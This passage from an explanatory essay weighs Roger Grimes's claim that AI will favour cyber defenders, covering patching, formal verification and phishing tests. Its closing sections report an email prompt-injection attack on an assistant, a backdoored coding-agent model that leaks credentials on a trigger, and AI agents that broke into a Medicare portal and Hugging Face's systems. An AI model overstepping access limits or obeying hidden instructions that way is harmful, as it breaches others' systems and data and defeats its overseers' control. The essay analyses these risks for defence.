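A patch can break the program it repairs, or another program that depends on it. Large organisations therefore test patches before installing them, and their systems remain exposed during the testing. Grimes called patching within a day "insane", although he thinks it necessary for flaws that attackers are exploiting. He says most organisations have never tested patches thoroughly. In his slides, he advises companies to reconsider how much disruption from bad patches they will tolerate.

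A series of outages in November 2026 showed what such disruption might look like. Between 11 and 17 November, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide. The Associated Press found no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack (*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, 2026). But organisations are rushing to patch flaws that AI has found, and the US director of national intelligence blamed the National Security Agency's outage on that work, while Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

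One confirmed case is a reason not to install every patch within hours, though it doesn't show that fast patching does more harm than good. When attackers exploit about one flaw in a hundred, an organisation that rushes every patch risks breaking its systems a hundred times to stop one likely attack. A hospital would do better to use CISA's questions to pick out the few patches to rush, and test the rest before installing them. AI agents could shorten the testing by trying each patch on a copy of the hospital's systems.

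### Will the number of flaws fall again?

Grimes expects AI to find and create a great many flaws at first, causing backlogs of unfinished patches. He then expects the number of flaws to fall; the numbers "will decline, perhaps significantly", but the time available for patching will stay short permanently. He is less hopeful in his March post, where he writes that AI will remove the easy bugs but more complex software will produce more complex ones.

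The first half of this prediction has come true, but the decline has not begun. October had the most CVEs of any month on record, and the daily rate was slightly higher in the first three weeks of November. At the Black Hat conference in August, Microsoft's David Weston said the company was seeing nine times as many vulnerabilities as in March, according to IANS's *MSFT Agentic Security Lead Says AI Is Making Critical Vulnerabilities Less Rare* (2026).

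The best reason to expect a decline is that AI can now help rule out whole classes of flaw. In formal verification, a programmer writes a mathematical proof that a program has some property, and a computer checks the proof. Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs someone tries, a proof can cover every input that meets its assumptions. Formal verification used to take far too much work for ordinary software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

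In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). Claude had to patch flaws in some of them first. Anthropic describes the work in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). One proof shows that certain test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

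A proof like this rules out one kind of mistake in one piece of software under stated conditions. It doesn't cover larger inputs or stop an employee from giving away a password. The 123 libraries are a tiny part of the software in use, and much of the rest runs on devices, such as industrial equipment and household appliances, that their owners rarely or never update. But for new software and well-maintained older software, the decline Grimes forecasts is plausible within some years, because AI could find or rule out most ordinary flaws before release, so those flaws would never need a CVE.

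A lower CVE count would not be enough to confirm the forecast. Help Net Security notes that the count often dips only because the people who process CVEs were ill or on holiday. A fall in the number of flaws that attackers exploit would be better evidence, but that number is still rising.

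## Why does Grimes expect the defenders to win, and is he right?

By March 2025, more than a year before he predicted a fall in the number of flaws, Grimes was already confident that defenders would win. He ended his article on malicious agents that month with "The good guys will win!" He wrote that he saw real hope of a safer future for the first time in his 36-year career.

Grimes argues that the good guys invented AI, keep improving it, spend far more on it and use it far better, while attackers copy them after a delay. He also expects the best algorithm designers to go to work for defenders and the internet's infrastructure to become safer. His "good guys" include the researchers and companies that build AI as well as the people who defend computers with it. The hospital described earlier defends computers but does not build AI, so it gains from the AI companies' lead only if it can use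 their tools to protect itself.

### The lead in invention and spending

Grimes dates the invention of AI to 1955, when a group of researchers gave the field its name. He accepts that inventing AI first doesn't stop others from using it. In the same article, he wrote that keeping AI from malware writers would work as well as keeping programming languages from virus writers had, which was "not at all!" Seven weeks later he told theCUBE that people seem to get past the safety rules of every good model "every single day", and that "we're going to lose that war". The criminals and spies in Anthropic's reports used Claude even though Anthropic was trying to keep them out.

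Defenders may well spend more on AI than attackers do, though Grimes gives no figures for either side. But they also have far more to protect. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security companies Mandiant and Armadin, said in March 2026 that one attacker "can create work for millions of defenders" (Otto, 2026, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*).

Grimes also thinks defenders misspend much of their money. He told theCUBE that social engineering and unpatched software cause 90% to 99% of successful attacks but get less than 3% of the industry's resources. He didn't give a source for the 3% figure. If he is roughly right, large budgets have not bought good protection so far, and defenders could misspend large AI budgets too.

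His claim that defenders understand AI better has more support. Software companies used Mythos to fix their products before attackers were known to have anything similar, and attackers' agents have mostly repeated familiar attacks.

### The attackers' delay

In May 2025 Grimes explained his rule that attackers follow six to twelve months behind. He said they have to learn a new technique, work out how to misuse it and build it into tools that ordinary criminals can run. At RSAC he had given a similar delay for real-time deepfakes, "half a year or a year", and a longer one in general. He cites no data for any of these figures.

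Events in 2026 suggest that the delay exists but may be shorter than he thinks. The hackers in Anthropic's report worked without the company's most capable models, but a rival to Mythos was generally available about a month after Anthropic announced Mythos. Criminals may need longer than that to build such a model into their tools.

The delay could shrink further as open models improve, because an attacker can run one on his own computer, where no company can block him. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at several technology companies, told Otto that once Chinese open models match the American models of March 2026, "every 19-year-old in St. Petersburg" would have the abilities of an elite vulnerability researcher.

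A delay of six to twelve months also wouldn't help defenders who take longer than that to install patches. In his May 2026 slides, Grimes says that 20% to 24% of vulnerable installations remain unpatched after a year, or forever. (He also gives an average patching time of one week, which must exclude these installations, because the mean would be at least 73 days if a fifth of patches took at least a year.)

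Many of them probably belong to organisations with few technical staff. The Cipher Brief's *Anthropic Mythos We've Opened Pandora's Box* lists county water utilities, regional hospitals, school districts and small electricity cooperatives among the places that run software "nobody has time to patch". It argues that better security at the largest companies "does not trickle down" to them and that they will stay exposed for years. This is the weakest point in Grimes's argument, because a lead among AI companies doesn't protect a hospital until somebody at the hospital, or an agent acting for it, installs the fix.

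### Talent and infrastructure

Grimes expects gifted mathematicians who would once have designed Wall Street trading algorithms to design defensive agents instead. At RSAC he said he would send a mathematically gifted child to a cybersecurity company. He offers no evidence that graduates are making this choice. Even if they do, attackers don't need to recruit equally good people, because they can use models that somebody else designed. The hacking group in Anthropic's report, which included two undergraduates, ran a team of agents on a model it hadn't built.

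A safer internet would matter more. Grimes expects infrastructure that makes it harder for attackers and their bots to hide. But finding attackers is only part of the problem. He also told theCUBE that China and Russia would not honour American arrest warrants.

There is little sign yet of the general improvement Grimes expects. In November 2026 Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, described computer infrastructure as "vulnerable and fragile", in an essay listed in Schneier on Security's *Essays in the Category "Computer and Information Security"*. Much of it is old, and unpaid hobbyists maintain a surprising amount of it. Stamos thinks much of the basic software may need rebuilding, because AI keeps finding flaws in code that thousands of people have reviewed, but he told Otto that "nobody is doing that". The security proofs that Claude wrote seven months later are only a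 start.

### KnowBe4's phishing tests

Grimes also argues that AI already protects people better than human administrators do. His main figure comes from KnowBe4's phishing tests, in which customers send their own staff harmless imitation phishing emails and give a lesson to those who fall for one. Either an administrator or KnowBe4's AI agents can choose the emails. Grimes told theCUBE that the AI's choices were 17% more effective at getting people to click, so if an administrator's choices fooled 100 employees, the AI's would fool about 117.

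Grimes considers this a good result. In November 2025 he reasoned that users who fail more tests get more training, which makes them less vulnerable to real phishing. The 17% supports only the first step. A harder test doesn't by itself make anyone more careful. An attacker would welcome the same figure, because it shows that AI is good at choosing bait. Grimes didn't say how many users the comparison covered or whether the two groups were alike, and he called the evidence "our limited testing".

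In the same interview, Grimes set a much stricter standard for success in the contest between good and bad bots, saying that an organisation should be "actually getting less breaches". He rejected compliance checklists and counts of bugs per thousand lines of code as substitutes. By that standard, the number of people who fail a phishing test is also a poor measure.

In March 2026 Grimes went further, writing that, according to KnowBe4's data, its AI tools reduce risk better than its traditional ones. He added, "This is not hype or salesmanship." In a webinar the next month, *AI and Quantum Computing Impacts on Cybersecurity* (Grimes, 2026), he said that a customer's risk falls more when AI chooses the tests and training than when a human administrator does. He mentioned KnowBe4's 70,000 customers and "lots of data", but gave no figures for the reduction and didn't explain how the company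 measures risk. KnowBe4 has its own risk score, and a better score would not necessarily mean fewer breaches.

The company could test the claim by assigning customers at random to AI or human selection and counting successful phishing attacks in each group. Without random assignment, customers who turn the AI on may be those who take security more seriously.

KnowBe4 sells the agents, and it has made contrasting predictions that could each give a customer a reason to buy defensive AI. In December 2025, KnowBe4 (2025) wrote that defenders were "positioned to gain a decisive advantage" from agentic AI. In April 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, KnowBe4's *CyberheistNews Vol 16 #15* (2026) warned that such models were "collapsing the cost of offense".

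When a vendor tells Grimes that a product uses AI, he sensibly replies, "So what?" He wants to know what the product can now do, regardless of whether it uses AI or ordinary programming. At RSAC he added that nobody should adopt agentic AI unless it produces better outcomes. KnowBe4's agents do seem to offer a new ability, because they choose more convincing emails, but he hasn't published the evidence that would show whether they produce better outcomes.

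### More victims before fewer?

By May 2026 Grimes sounded less confident. In his slides he forecasts "more victims" and says that attackers "will be more successful, more often", because AI can carry out attacks that used to be too complicated for most criminals. Since patching and testing take time, he expects a "permanent negative asymmetry for defenders". Yet near the end he writes "All is not lost" and repeats that the good guys invented AI and use it more.

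Grimes's prediction of "more victims" is consistent with his earlier optimism because he expects the number of flaws to fall later. Defenders could fare worse for some years before their position improves.

The word "permanent" is harder to explain. Perhaps he means that defenders will always have too little time to fix each flaw, even when there are fewer flaws. Suppose the number of usable flaws fell by three quarters, but each remaining flaw became twice as likely to let an attacker in before the patch. The hospital would then suffer half as many break-ins, even though it would be at a greater disadvantage with each flaw. Grimes doesn't make this argument, but it is the best way to reconcile his statements.

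In *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance*, written before today's agents existed, Schneier (2018) gave a better reason than Grimes's for expecting AI to help defenders. He observed that computers are fast, while people are slow but can reason. An attacker's computer can launch attacks in milliseconds and infect millions of machines, but a defender needs people to tell a real attack from a false alarm and to understand what is happening. If software can do that reasoning, defenders lose their main handicap. This argument doesn't depend on who invented AI or who spends more. But Schneier expected AI only to bring defence "up to par with offense", and he warned that it would probably create new imbalances that nobody could foresee. AI now finds flaws much faster than people can repair them, which is one such imbalance.

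In October 2025 Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron were more worried about attackers. They wrote on Schneier on Security that AI threatened to "tip the scales completely" in the attackers' favour, since defenders could no longer count on having time to patch. They also described how defence might catch up. AI would first help researchers find flaws, and companies would then start searching for them routinely. Later, software makers would repair flaws automatically before release, and finally organisations would patch other companies' products themselves, without waiting for the makers. That last step would help the hospital most, but somebody would have to take responsibility if its own patch broke the appointments program. The three writers called all of this speculation.

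By April 2026 Schneier had combined the two views. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) wrote that AI would favour the "defense eventually, probably". They were most hopeful about phones, browsers and major internet services, which are easy to patch. Because cars, electrical transformers and old banking and airline systems are not easy to patch, Schneier and Raghavan expected perhaps "a few years of constant hacks" first.

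Mandia and Stamos gave similar timings in March. Mandia predicted "a perfect storm for offense over the next year or two", and Stamos predicted two to three years of upheaval. Mandia's company sells AI security, so he, like Grimes, has a commercial interest in the forecast.

These specialists could all be wrong, but the delays in patching support their view. Grimes is probably right that defenders of well-maintained software will end up better off. For organisations that patch slowly, the next few years look worse, and nobody has shown that they will benefit from the later improvement.

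### Will the best algorithms decide it?

In *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, Justin Elze (2026) of the security company TrustedSec doubts that faster AI will decide the contest. He accepts that Mythos is a real advance but argues that most organisations are breached through phishing, stolen passwords and known flaws they never fixed. Attackers "need one workable path", and most organisations leave several open. A hospital with an excellent defensive agent could still lose its files if one stolen password opened every computer.

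Elze also argues that earlier waves of attack ended when the systems changed, citing card theft from American shops. Thieves broke into the networks of Target, Home Depot and other chains and copied card numbers from the memory of the payment systems. Better alarms didn't stop them, but the thefts became less profitable when chip cards made copied numbers less useful in shops and encryption kept thieves from reading the numbers.

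This is a problem for Grimes's slogan that "the best algorithms will win", but it fits his hope for safer infrastructure and his practical advice. His slides recommend logins that phishing can't defeat and networks divided so that an intruder can't move freely, and neither requires AI. Elze adds that attackers usually move on to something else after such a change, so defenders may defeat one kind of attack without winning for good.

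### Agents that fit neither side

Grimes expects people to stay involved, although the picture of good bots fighting bad bots leaves them out. In November 2025 he wrote, "may the best AI/human combination win", and in his slides a person stays "in-the-loop" at critical decisions.

Human approval takes time, however. Mandia says his company's attack agents pursue hundreds of lines of work at once and start the next step within microseconds. That is a claim about his own product, but even a much slower agent could do a lot of damage while a hospital's agent waited until morning for permission. The hospital could reduce the problem by deciding in advance which steps its agent may take alone. It might let the agent disconnect an office computer, which is easy to reverse, but require approval to shut down equipment in an operating theatre, which could kill a patient.

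A defender's agent can also end up working for an attacker. Grimes's example is an assistant that reads and summarises someone's email. An attacker sends a message containing hidden instructions, the assistant follows them, and the attacker gets into the computer. In the April webinar Grimes said we need to "protect the agents that protect us", because anyone who can manipulate a person's agent can exploit the person. KnowBe4 is also developing products to protect agents.

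An agent can also be compromised before it reads anything. Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "AI"* quotes researchers who cheaply built a tampered model and ran it in a programming agent. The model behaved normally until a trigger appeared, then sent the user's project credentials to an outsider. Such attacks weaken the case for simply adding more good bots, because a patching agent needs permission to change software across the hospital, and whoever hijacks it may get the same permission.

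Other agents have caused breaches without any malicious owner or hijacker. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

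After reviewing billions of agent runs, OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. It emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, and staff there didn't notice the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

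The AI company Hugging Face suffered a more elaborate break-in in July. The intruders were OpenAI models taking an internal test of their ability to exploit flaws, though the break-in looked like the work of skilled attackers. The models stole internal credentials and carried out thousands of actions over a weekend, according to Schneier on Security's *Essays in the Category "AI and Large Language Models"*. OpenAI had put them in an environment without internet access but had turned off the filters against offensive hacking, according to Schneier on Security's *Latest Essays*.

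Schneier explains such behaviour in *AI doesn't have to go rogue to break the world* (2026). People never state every limit on what they want. Someone who asks a friend for coffee doesn't have to say not to snatch a cup from a stranger, because the friend already understands that. An AI model may lack that understanding and take any route that satisfies the request. One researcher tried to teach a robot vacuum cleaner not to bump into things, and it learned to drive backwards because it had no sensors at the back. An agent sent to find data on medical spending may likewise treat a locked portal as an obstacle to get around.

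Grimes's slides list "unexpected emergent behavior" among the dangers of AI, but his contest between good and bad bots doesn't include it. The owner's intentions make little difference to the hospital's security staff, because the same patch keeps out a thief's agent and a careless researcher's. Intentions matter more for the law, because threatening criminals with prison doesn't stop an agent whose owner meant no harm. An Australian government review therefore suggested a new offence for AI companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. The government has accepted the review's recommendations and plans a dedicated AI safety regulator.

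In *Etzioni on AI*, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argues that better alignment, meaning training models to do what people intend, won't prevent the next break-in, so companies should restrict what an agent can access. Such restrictions would also help against hijacking. If the hospital's agent could install only patches digitally signed by the software's maker, an attacker who took control of it could not use it to install malicious software.
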